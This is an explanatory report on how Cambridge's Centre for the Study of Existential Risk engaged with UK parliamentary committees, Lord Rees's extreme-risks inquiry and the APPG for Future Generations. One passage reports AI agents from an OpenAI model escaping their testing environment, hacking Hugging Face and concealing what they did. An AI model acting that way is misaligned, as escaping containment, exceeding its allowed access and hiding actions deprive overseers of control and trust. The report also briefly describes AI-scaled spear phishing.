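# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and UK policy: its work with Parliament and government

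## What CSER is and its evidence to Parliament on AI

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its researchers work on biological and environmental dangers as well as artificial intelligence (AI). They have also tried to change how Parliament and the British government deal with such risks, by giving evidence to parliamentary committees, supporting a cross-party group of MPs and peers that began among Cambridge students, and working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. One of CSER's founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, sits in the House of Lords. Most claims about what this work achieved come from the people who did it or from their university.

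Rees founded the centre in November 2012 with Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That date comes from *Existential Risk*, a case study the University of Cambridge wrote for the national assessment of research. Universities use these case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia, and public funding depends partly on the assessment, so the document is useful for facts but its claims of influence need more care. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. According to the centre's *About us* page, it launched a sister body in 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years. Both centres now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which dates from 2023. Their people overlap, so it is sometimes hard to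 tell which centre's advice a committee was using.

### How an inquiry works

A select committee is a cross-party committee of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report, to which the government responds. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed one to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. It was a special inquiry committee, which the Lords sets up to study a single subject and then dissolves.

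Three weeks later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published eleven questions in its *Call for evidence* (2017). Anyone could answer, in no more than six sides of A4, by 6 September. The committee asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples. It decided which submissions to accept as evidence, and normally published those on its website. A submission's presence there therefore shows only that the committee accepted it.

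Oral evidence is by invitation, so the committee has more control over whose views it hears. Witnesses answer questions in public, and the transcript numbers each question. For example, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) covers the session of 17 October 2017, in which peers put questions 18 to 28 to a professor of robot ethics and to Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body. The committee's final report cites question 24 in a footnote to a sentence about AI and fake news. Footnotes like this are the main way to trace an idea from a witness to a committee.

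The committee published its report in April 2018, and the government replied in June. The Lords could timetable a debate only after that reply, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Peers debated the report on 19 November, and Rees called it "timely and balanced" (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

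Ministers have to respond to a committee's recommendations but can reject them, so a citation in a committee's report is weak evidence of influence on policy. A footnote shows only that whoever drafted the report had the document and found it useful for one sentence. Showing that the document changed policy would require evidence that the committee made a proposal because of it, and that the government then acted on that proposal. The first is hard to establish for the Lords committee, which received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, because on most subjects several of them made the same point.

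### The 2017 submission and the committee's answer

Simon Beard of CSER wrote the centre's best-known contribution to this inquiry. His colleagues Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield added to it, as did Martina Kunz of the Leverhulme Centre and Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire. CSER posted a summary on 20 October 2017, six weeks after the deadline; the committee allowed contributors to publicise their evidence only after acceptance. The committee's list of witnesses has one submission under Beard and Avin, AIC0150, which is almost certainly this one, and two more under CSER, AIC0237 and AIC0239. It shows no hearing for Beard, Avin or CSER, but it shows one for Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He answered the inquiry's first eight questions and spoke to peers about extreme risks from AI.

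*Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) has three parts, each responding to one of the committee's questions. The first covers the benefits of AI and argues that the committee should care about their distribution as much as their size. If a technology makes a country much richer but nearly all of the gain goes to a few firms, the total leaves out what matters most. The second part discusses whether future advances could pose "catastrophic risk". The third, on governance, is cautious about government intervention, which might reduce the risks but could also make them worse. Beard's only specific request to the committee in the summary is the one about distribution.

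The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence came to much the same view on that point. In *AI in the UK* (2018), it called the risk of greater social and regional inequality "very real", asked the government to set out plans for dealing with it, and wanted the Social Mobility Commission to cover automation in its annual report. We can't infer much about Beard's influence from this, because the committee had already asked in its call for evidence who was gaining most and least from AI. Its pages on inequality also credit others, including the Charities Aid Foundation, the BBC and the journalist Sarah O'Connor.

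The committee took a different view of catastrophe. Members said they had discussed machines that far surpass human abilities, but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They confined the report almost entirely to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. Based on evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, they saw "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They also thought it too early for AI-specific regulation and preferred to rely on existing regulators, guided by five shared ethical principles. Their position on regulation is consistent with Beard's warning that intervention can backfire, but also with the evidence of anyone who wanted less regulation.

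One such witness was the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data policy. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace gave its view that there was "little to no evidence" for fears of human extinction or enslavement, and called fears of mass job losses, loss of privacy and bias similarly exaggerated. Wallace argued that AI needs a large supply of data, so overzealous data protection law would hold back AI firms and deprive the public of the long-term benefits.

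Wallace had a point about extinction in 2017. Beard was concerned about future advances, and nobody could cite an AI system that had come close to causing a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about how much the lack of past cases should count when the event could happen only once. CSER's researchers have a partial answer, which the University of Cambridge calls structured expert elicitation. When there is too little data for a forecast, they question specialists, using procedures meant to control for the specialists' biases. This will probably not satisfy a reader who wants to see harm before restricting an industry. The committee agreed with Wallace about extinction but disagreed with him on most other points. It asked for new ways to audit datasets for prejudice, a Law Commission review of legal liability, and significant public spending on retraining.

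The evidence has changed since. A later Lords committee, reporting on large language models, gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood", though not within three years. The subject was still a small part of its report, and a peer in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* counted seven paragraphs on it out of 259. Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that in the summer of 2026 AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked into the company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. This is a long way from extinction, but it is observed behaviour of a kind that Wallace could fairly say was missing nine years earlier.

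### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and footnote 9

CSER's most visible appearance in the 2018 Lords report concerns the malicious use of AI, not extinction. It stems from a workshop that CSER organised with the Future of Humanity Institute. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published the resulting paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2018. Other institutions involved included OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. CSER later said the aim was to work out how criminals, terrorists and rogue states could use AI over the next five years, and how to stop them.

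Brundage, Avin and colleagues made four general recommendations, including that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse, and that AI researchers take seriously the "dual-use" nature of their work, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends, and let this affect their priorities and norms. They described spear phishing as one danger. In spear phishing, a fraudster tailors an email to one particular victim, usually to steal sensitive information. Writing these emails takes human labour, which limits how many people a fraudster can target, but software that writes them removes that limit.

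The Lords committee opened its report with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI. In one scene, you get an email from your partner asking for your bank login details. You decide that it is probably a fake, and wonder how the spammers captured his writing style so well. In footnote 9, attached to that sentence, the committee explained how automation could scale up spear phishing and referred the reader to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, naming CSER as one of five institutions behind it. The committee used the paper to show that an invented scene was realistic, and attached no finding or recommendation to it there. This minor role is consistent with the access date in the footnote, 1 March 2018, which was more than two months after the last hearing and twelve days before the order to print.

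The University of Cambridge nevertheless offers footnote 9 as evidence of the work's impact, along with a footnote in an American government-led report. Footnote 9 confirms that the work was cited, but that is not enough to support a claim about its effect on policy.

Other pages of the same Lords report support a stronger case. On 16 November 2017 six members of the committee visited Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz gave a talk on "bad actors" in AI. The committee's note of the visit records them warning that AI could "super-charge" targeted cyberattacks and that there was a danger of an international arms race. They also said researchers needed to consider the multiple uses of their work, not only the optimistic ones. The report's main text on criminal misuse opens with nearly the same phrase, a worry about AI "super-charging conventional cyber-attacks", but the committee's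 staff may have supplied the wording in both places.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also discusses a bolder proposal from the Cambridge session, that researchers should not publish the roughly 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse. It credits this proposal to the Leverhulme Centre, which hosted the session, and not to CSER. Witnesses from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College preferred guidelines to fixed rules, and the committee did not adopt the proposal. It made the milder recommendation that universities and research councils fund AI research only after applicants had shown how others might misuse the work and how they would prevent it.

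This recommendation is close to what Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked of researchers, and closer still to what the CSER speakers had told the peers in November. The talk may not have produced the recommendation, since the Future of Humanity Institute had submitted written evidence on spear phishing and people from the Leverhulme Centre were making similar arguments in the same room. Even so, a talk to members followed by a similar formal recommendation is better evidence of influence than a footnote to a short story.

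The university says the report prompted a series of workshops on propaganda and machine learning, which CSER ran with the Alan Turing Institute and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It also says CSER's recommendation led OpenAI to decide in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. OpenAI had helped to produce the report, so its decision is weak evidence of CSER's own influence.

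### Later evidence on AI

CSER staff also gave evidence to a later Lords inquiry into national risk planning. Beard answered questions on technology before the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in January 2021, and *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, set out the centre's approach to extreme risks. Jess Whittlestone, who helped to prepare that document, later co-wrote evidence on AI governance for a Commons inquiry, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, but she did so for CLTR, not CSER. Nobody from CSER was a witness at that inquiry's first hearing, in January 2023.

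On 13 October 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. By then the government had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models but had not legislated for them. According to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. They then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the government's AI Security Institute and senior officials. The announcement does not list CSER among the witnesses. The committee plans separate calls for written evidence on specific questions, rather than opening with a general call like the one Beard answered in 2017, and will keep the inquiry open as each piece of work ends.

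## Martin Rees and the Lords inquiry into extreme risks

Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER, is a crossbench member of the House of Lords, meaning he belongs to no party group. Members can propose the subject of an inquiry, sit on the committee, question its witnesses and speak when the House debates its report, whereas outside researchers can answer a committee's questions but have little say in what it studies. In 2020 Rees proposed an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for disasters, and he then sat on the committee that carried it out. CSER gave evidence to the committee.

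### The proposal of July 2020

Peers who want a special inquiry apply to the Liaison Committee, which makes recommendations to the House (House of Lords, 2020). The House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020) is the transcript of the committee's video hearing on 13 July 2020 with the backers of three shortlisted ideas. Lord Moynihan wanted an inquiry into sport and recreation. Lord Ravensdale and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, wanted one into the government's plans for net zero carbon emissions. Rees asked for a year-long inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning, and said that 21 peers had expressed interest.

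Rees began with the pandemic. The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of threats to the UK. He pointed out that the 2017 register had put the death toll from a new virus at up to 100. He thought the country was just as complacent about other events that had never happened on the scale of Covid-19, such as a widespread failure of the electricity grid or the deliberate release of a pathogen.

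Rees's main argument was that too little is spent on reducing extreme risks. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, as an insurer does when working out a premium, gives a rough figure for what it is worth paying each year to eliminate the risk. If, to use invented numbers, a long national power failure had a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost £500 billion, the expected loss would be £5 billion a year. A programme that halved the probability would save £2.5 billion a year on average, so it would be worth funding at any annual cost below that. Rees put the sum for the real risks "in the billions or tens of billions" and called current spending "peanuts in comparison".

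The argument's weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure for an event with few or no precedents. If the chance in the invented example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would fall to £500 million a year. The argument is therefore most convincing where even the lowest plausible estimate would justify spending more than the government already does. Rees didn't give the Liaison Committee any estimates, or a figure for current spending, that would show this.

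He also questioned the discount rate in the Treasury's Green Book, its guidance on appraising public spending. Discounting makes a future benefit count for less than the same benefit today. In another invented example, avoiding a £100 billion loss 50 years from now is worth about £14 billion today at a discount rate of 4% a year, but about £61 billion at 1%. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether prevention looks worthwhile.

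The peers on the Liaison Committee liked the subject but worried about duplication. Earl Howe noted that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was already looking into biosecurity. He said he had lost count of the inquiries into Covid-19 and wanted this one to avoid the pandemic altogether. Lord Judge asked for an assurance that the new inquiry would not interfere with the Lords' own Covid-19 Committee, which had first met the month before. Rees agreed with both of them and said the inquiry would look at generic questions, such as how much to invest against uncertain long-term threats. When Baroness Hayter asked whether a risk register should cover an American president who undermined people's faith in government, he replied that this was a serious worry but beyond what a one-year inquiry could take on.

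Staff of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, the cross-party group that began among Cambridge students, say that they helped to create the committee and that it was approved in April 2020. That date is too early, because the proposal was still only on a shortlist at the time of the July hearing. The House appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 15 October 2020, to consider these subjects "in the context of disruptive national hazards". This remit was narrower than the one Rees had described in July, when he stressed that catastrophes could spread globally.

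### What CSER told the committee

The committee published its call for evidence on 23 December 2020, and its first question was what people understood by "extreme risk". Avin and colleagues answered for CSER that the term covers global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could cause significant loss of life or value across the whole world. Researchers haven't agreed on a threshold, but some put it at the death of a tenth of humanity and others at 10 million deaths. An existential risk is one humanity could not recover from, so it is unprecedented by definition and any response has to come before the event.

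They recommended breaking the analysis of an extreme risk into three parts: a critical system that the threat could push past its safe limits, a mechanism that could spread the damage to most of the world, and the ways in which people might fail to prevent or contain either. A critical system is any system, from the physical environment to institutions and technologies, that must function normally for humanity to survive in its present form. In a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, and the disease has to disrupt it badly enough to kill a large share of those infected. Transport networks and human contact spread the disease around the world. The third part is the failure of governments to identify and contain it quickly enough.

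This scheme gives a government several places to intervene. The government could, for example, pay for treatments, prepare to restrict travel, or improve disease surveillance, and any of these might prevent the catastrophe even if the others failed. A register that lists "pandemic" as a single event with a single score does not show these choices. Avin and colleagues made a similar point about earthquakes, which are a risk only where people have built infrastructure that an earthquake can destabilise.

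They mainly asked for a government risk assessment that could handle global catastrophic and existential risks as well as floods and terrorist attacks. They also wanted more capacity for regular, transparent foresight work across different areas of risk, and risk assessment from the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology. They saw a chance for the UK to take an early lead on arms control for military AI, especially where it affects nuclear forces. Other requests were much vaguer. For instance, they asked the committee to consider how rising inequality might undermine efforts against extreme risks, which is a reasonable question but hard to turn into a recommendation a minister could accept or refuse.

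Simon Beard was more direct in person. In the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), the transcript of the session on technology on 13 January 2021, Beard criticised the National Security Risk Assessment for covering only the immediate future, although technological risks take years to reach their full extent. Beard also said that it treated risks as separate events that come from outside, and gave a lot of attention to attacks but very little to systemic risks. Beard added that because the assessment was classified, it did not get the kind of peer review Beard would expect for academic work.

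Beard gave two examples of what goes wrong. In the first, CSER had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when buying them, but only under current conditions, and did not consider how they would interact with the technologies of 10, 20 or 30 years later. The second was the national biosecurity strategy, which had recommended building up general defences such as stocks of protective equipment and laboratory capacity. Beard said the government instead followed its risk assessment, which had singled out pandemic influenza, and so neglected other biological risks.

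Asked about horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging threats, Beard supported it but warned against the hype. Beard said there was evidence that trained forecasters could make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but no real evidence that any individual was better than anyone else beyond that. Horizon scanning was valuable, Beard argued, because it brought together people with different knowledge, so the government should publish how it was done and let anyone it had left out object.

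Catherine Rhodes, also of CSER, gave oral evidence on biosecurity alongside Cassidy Nelson of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the legal scholar Opi Outhwaite. The committee listed Rhodes under the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, which sent its own written evidence. The committee's report quoted Nelson and Outhwaite in its box on biological security.

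### The report of December 2021

The committee received 99 pieces of written evidence and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. It published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021. Rees had told the Liaison Committee that a one-year inquiry should not be too ambitious, but the report contained 59 conclusions and recommendations, on subjects ranging from Treasury accounting to emergency plans for reservoirs.

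Much of the criticism concerned the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. Officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and scored its likelihood within two years and its impact, each on a scale of one to five. Each extra point stood for a tenfold increase. A risk that scored one for likelihood and five for impact therefore had the same expected loss as one that scored five for likelihood and one for impact, and on Rees's insurance argument the two would deserve similar spending. The committee found that in practice the process was biased against unlikely but severe events.

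It also found that the two-year horizon was too short, that the assessment dealt poorly with risks that set off other risks, and that the government kept far too much of it secret. It proposed a five-year horizon, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely or especially serious risks. Officials would judge how likely each risk was and how vulnerable the country was to it, and would publish the less classified version of the assessment except where this would directly endanger national security. The most ambitious proposal was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would set standards and audit how well departments had prepared.

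The committee's conclusions on spending were close to what Rees had argued in July 2020, but its reasoning was different. It concluded that the Green Book's discount rates favoured short-term gains and discouraged spending on prevention, and it asked for a spending target for resilience. It thought that the likelihood of many risks could not be accurately quantified, and that scoring them anyway could create false confidence. This is a problem for an argument that starts by multiplying a probability by a loss. The committee preferred general resilience, meaning an ability to cope with shocks whatever their cause, and wanted to base the target on the capabilities the country needed. It cited research which found that measures to reduce disaster risk yield benefits of about four times their cost on average. That is probably a sounder basis for a budget than an invented premium, although an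 average over ordinary disasters is weak evidence about events on the scale that Rees had in mind.

### What the committee took from CSER

The House of Lords report cites CSER's evidence in its passages on skills, foresight and international cooperation. The committee quoted the centre's submission on the need for international agreements against global risks, and reported Beard's warning about hype. It came closest to adopting a CSER request when it recommended that the government make more use of "Futures techniques", including horizon scanning. The footnote that cites CSER on this point also cites Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the committee had also heard how Singapore's government ties scenario planning to its budget. The recommendation leaves out Beard's condition about publishing how the work was done.

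The committee did not follow CSER on larger questions. It defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, at a global, national or regional level. A disaster confined to one part of Britain could meet this definition while falling far below CSER's thresholds. None of the 59 conclusions and recommendations mentions existential risk, human extinction or AI. The committee's specific request for international work was a global disease surveillance system, which the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had called for. The committee did not request arms control for military AI.

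The committee also needed a way to group risks, and CSER's three-part analysis could have supplied one. The committee instead chose a scheme by the German risk scholar Ortwin Renn, who had given evidence at an earlier session than Beard. Renn sorts risks by how much is known about their likelihood and damage, and by features such as delay and public concern, so that the risks in each group call for similar management. This suits officials who have to decide how to handle a long list of risks. CSER's analysis better explains how a single threat could become a global catastrophe, but this wasn't the committee's main concern.

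Beard's criticisms of the risk assessment fared better. The committee agreed with nearly all of them, but so many witnesses made the same complaints that it is difficult to credit Beard with this. Vallance told the committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and Carina Fearnley of University College London also objected to the short horizon. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, wanted the process opened to wider consultation, and even the official in charge of it, Roger Hargreaves, said that finding independent challenge was probably his highest priority. The committee cited these witnesses rather than Beard on secrecy and timescales.

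Rees's own influence is easier to see. In July 2020 he proposed asking whether the risk register was adequate, whether the government was spending enough on preparation, whether the Green Book's discount rate was appropriate, and whether the government was planning properly for international cooperation. The report has conclusions on all four, and its introduction repeats his example of the 100 deaths. Some of this would have come up in any inquiry held during a pandemic, and the committee's evidence on the Green Book came from Ricketts and the former minister Oliver Letwin. But Rees had raised all four questions before the committee was set up.

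### Members with ties to CSER

Three of the committee's twelve members declared a connection with the centre. Rees registered his involvement in relevant research there and at the Royal Society. Browne, whose proposal had competed with Rees's in July, and Lord Triesman were both visiting researchers at CSER. Before questioning Beard's panel, Browne told the hearing about his post and said he had not been visiting much recently. At the same hearing, Rees asked whether AI would feed an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders, and Beard answered. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, the first witness that morning, had recommended Rees's book *On the Future* as the starting point for any discussion of technological risk.

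CSER was not a special case, though its ties to the committee look rather cosy. Baroness McGregor-Smith was president of the British Chambers of Commerce, whose director-general gave oral evidence. Lord Clement-Jones sat on the advisory board of Airmic, an association of risk managers that sent a written submission. The chair, Lord Arbuthnot, advised a council on the security of electricity infrastructure, and the council also submitted evidence. Such overlaps follow from how the Lords chooses its inquiries. Moynihan told the Liaison Committee that he had been asked whether his proposal would make the best use of members' knowledge and expertise, and peers who know a subject well tend to know the people who study it.

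The declarations make the committee's citations weaker evidence that CSER's work was persuasive than citations from an unconnected committee would be. One of the centre's founders had proposed the inquiry, and a quarter of the members had links to the centre, so one would expect a few citations even if the evidence had changed nobody's mind. There is little sign, though, that the three members steered the committee towards CSER's views. They were outnumbered three to one, and the committee adopted neither the centre's definition of extreme risk nor its method of analysis. Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute were at least as prominent as CSER's. Millett and Nelson were witnesses, and the philosopher Toby Ord submitted written evidence.

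Membership also gave Rees and his colleagues access that CSER's researchers lacked. In June 2021, five months after Beard had complained that outsiders could not examine the National Security Risk Assessment, the government let the committee read the less highly classified version. The committee also held two private conversations to advise ministers on possible changes to the assessment, first with Penny Mordaunt and later with Michael Ellis, her successor as Paymaster General. It kept the contents of the assessment out of its report and gave no details of its advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the advice came from Rees or from CSER's research.

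## The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has no formal powers or public funding, and is much weaker than the select committee on which Rees sat. An outside secretariat organises events, does research and recruits members. The APPG for Future Generations began with a paper by Cambridge students, and Rees was one of its first officers.

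### Why the students chose an APPG

In early 2017, members of two student societies, one of which CSER had helped create the year before, were studying how governments could represent people who have not been born yet. This led to a paper by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, which compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales. They argued that governments neglect catastrophic risks partly because a country that pays to reduce a global risk bears the whole cost but shares the benefits with the rest of the world, including many people who are not yet alive to vote.

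Jones and colleagues judged each institution by its effect on decisions, its contribution to public debate and how long it lasted. The two with the strongest powers did not last. Hungary's commissioner, created in 2008, could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, with police backing, and took on more than 200 substantive cases a year. By 2012 a new constitution had removed most of the office's powers. Israel's commission had an effective veto over legislation and ended after a single five-year term. The official reason was cost, but members of the Israeli parliament also said it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Finland's Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of parliament from all parties, had little formal power but had been running since 1993. Singapore had a successful futures unit in the prime minister's office, but a single party had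 governed there for half a century, so Jones and colleagues doubted that the model would transfer.

Jones and colleagues concluded that a new British body should not start with strong powers, because Parliament can repeal any law it passes and could easily get rid of a commissioner who annoyed it. An APPG needed no legislation, could build support in several parties, and might later lead to a formal select committee. CSER argued similarly at the time that an APPG would have direct access to political decisions while staying independent of the government. Jones and colleagues admitted that their proposals might not be nearly enough, but thought a small step was better than none. They suggested CSER or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a backer.

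Six institutions are weak evidence that these bodies are abolished because of their power, and the paper itself includes a British counterexample. The Sustainable Development Commission could only advise, yet the government scrapped it in 2010. Still, an APPG was one of the few things that students could set up.

### Who created it

Two of the students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, spent the summer of 2017 asking everyone they knew in policy for introductions to MPs. Sam Hilton, who later ran the secretariat, describes this in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). The group held its first meeting in October 2017. CSER reported that members elected the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and Bambos Charalambous as vice-chair, with Cheryl Gillan and Rees as officers.

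The public launch followed on 22 January 2018. Angus Hanton, a guest who campaigns on fairness between generations, wrote in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* that Rees told the audience change was unlikely to start with politicians and would need a large public movement. The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman warned that the issue would be drowned out if its supporters looked for consensus, although a cross-party group relies largely on consensus.

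Accounts differ on who created the group. In January 2018 CSER reported that Cambridge students had created it and were running its secretariat, which CSER hosted. In its 2021 case study for the national research assessment, the University of Cambridge wrote that "CSER researchers created that APPG". The two accounts are partly compatible, because Jones was both a doctoral student and a CSER research affiliate at the time, and joined the centre's staff in 2019. But the case study does not mention Stokes.

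The 2018 version is more believable because CSER had reason to take the credit but gave it to the students. Hanton, an outsider, also described an effort by Cambridge students and graduates led by Stokes and Jones. In an article that CSER reposted, the students wrote that they had "mobilized academics, industry leaders, MPs and Peers". The university's best evidence is a statement from the group's coordinator that it would not exist without CSER's research on representing future generations. This supports giving credit to the paper, which CSER researchers supervised, but does not show that those researchers founded the group.

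### Staff, money and members

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019. It held an event about every three months, and few parliamentarians came. Hilton, then a civil servant, had encouraged Stokes and Jones to look for a grant, and they raised £28,000 through the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) The grant paid for Hilton to work four days a week and Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defence and foresight, to work one day. Natasha Brian joined them full-time in spring 2020.

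Membership of the APPG for Future Generations rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020 and 108 in June 2021. In its first impact report, the group put its costs at about £38,000 for the 15 months to May 2020, nearly all of it for salaries. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gives a cost of £63,500 for the next 13 months. These figures understate the resources involved because the staff accepted low pay. The group estimated that the first period would have cost about £80,000 at the salaries Hilton and Baylon could have earned elsewhere.

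Much of the secretariat's work was drafting newspaper articles, letters to ministers and speaking notes for politicians to use. In May 2021, for example, it supplied some of the words for a speech in which the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse called for a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. The group also found that by 2021 people in Parliament were saying "future generations" 3.6 times as often as in 2013. Some of that increase must have come from the group's own drafting, as Brian and Hilton acknowledged.

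CSER contributed mainly through its people. It hosted the secretariat for the first year, and Haydn Belfield then acted as its contact with the group. Avin, Beard, Catherine Rhodes and Julius Weitzdörfer spoke at a series of five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, and Beard wrote the report on them. Rees gave his time as the sponsoring peer.

Later funding came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 it had given more than $250,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given more than $60,000, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER with Rees, is a well-known backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the group's impact reports do not mention him or identify the donors behind the fund's grants.

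### Lord Bird's Bill

The group's biggest campaign was for a bill that Lord Bird was already planning when he became co-chair in February 2019. Bird is a crossbench peer who founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell. The secretariat spent about a quarter of its time on his campaign in both periods.

Bird introduced the Bill in the Lords on 8 January 2020. According to Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2020), it would have required public bodies to meet wellbeing objectives, publish assessments of how their proposals would affect future generations, and account for what they spent on prevention. Companies would have had to consider their impact on the country's wellbeing. The Bill would also have created a UK-wide Commissioner for Future Generations and a joint committee of both Houses.

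The University of Cambridge reports that CSER researchers advised on the drafting and that the Bill included some of the student paper's recommendations. It also reports Bird as saying that neither the campaign nor the draft would have existed without the centre. The joint committee resembles the select committee that Jones and colleagues wanted in the longer term, and the impact assessments resemble their proposal that ministers describe the long-term risks of every government bill. However, Bird told the Lords that his Bill was "based very much on the Welsh Bill", the source of its proposal for a commissioner. His opening speech was about homelessness, housing and mental health, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

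The Bill was also more ambitious than the paper, in which Jones and colleagues had warned against giving a new institution too much power too early. In the debate of 13 March 2020, Baroness Andrews hoped for a commissioner with "teeth", who could investigate public bodies and take them to court.

Rees told Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, that private members' bills, which are introduced by individual members rather than the government, are very hard to get through Parliament. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the Bill as it stood. The secretariat helped redraft it to appeal to Conservatives, and Bird introduced the new version in May 2021, after coming first in the ballot that gives some of these bills priority. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and vice-chair of the group, took up a version in the Commons. Only three peers spoke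 against Bird's Bill in the Lords, and by October 2021 it had reached committee stage. Neither version became law. Brian and Hilton had already advised putting less effort into the Bill in its current form and more into smaller changes in the same direction.

### Missed targets

The group was fairly open about its failures. In 2020 it said it had not yet led to any concrete change in UK policy or law. It had organised a letter from researchers to party leaders before the 2019 election, but had no evidence that the letter affected any manifesto. For 2020–21 it reported meeting 59% of its targets, against a goal of 80%, though its own count of 15 out of 26 fully met is closer to 58%. It had wanted 10% of all MPs and peers as members and got 7.5%.

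The most serious failure was an inquiry into long-term policymaking, which began in 2019. It heard from former heads of the civil service, former ministers and the Nobel prize-winning economist Angus Deaton, among others. The group planned to publish its findings in early 2021, but they were still unpublished in December 2025, and by then the draft needed rewriting.

### How the group scored its own impact

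The group put numbers on its claims of success, which makes them unusually easy to examine. Hilton explains the method in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), posted under the name weeatquince. Attribution is the share of the outside work behind a policy change that one organisation did, so the shares of all the organisations involved add up to 100%. Counterfactual impact is the probability that the change would not have happened without that organisation, and these figures can total well over 100%. Suppose two charities each do half the outside work on a reform that would have failed if either had been absent. Each then has an attribution of 50% and a counterfactual impact of 100%.

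In 2021 Brian and Hilton had two successes. The first was the government's promise to review how it assessed risks. In 2020 Hilton and Baylon, as CSER research affiliates, had written *Risk management in the UK*, a paper on what the country could learn from Covid-19 and whether it was ready for the next disaster. They wrote it with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told them by email that the government planned to review its method. The government made the promise public in March 2021 in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and the deputy national security adviser thanked Hilton in a letter for contributing to it.

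Brian and Hilton gave the group an attribution of 85% for this, citing the letter, the emails and the attendance at the paper's launch in February 2021. The letter and emails are reasonable evidence that officials had read the paper. The launch is weak evidence because it took place three months after officials privately committed themselves. Brian and Hilton also seem to have miscounted the audience. They mention "over 32" parliamentarians in one place, but their detailed list has 32 people in total, of whom 23 were parliamentarians and nine were officials and parliamentary staff.

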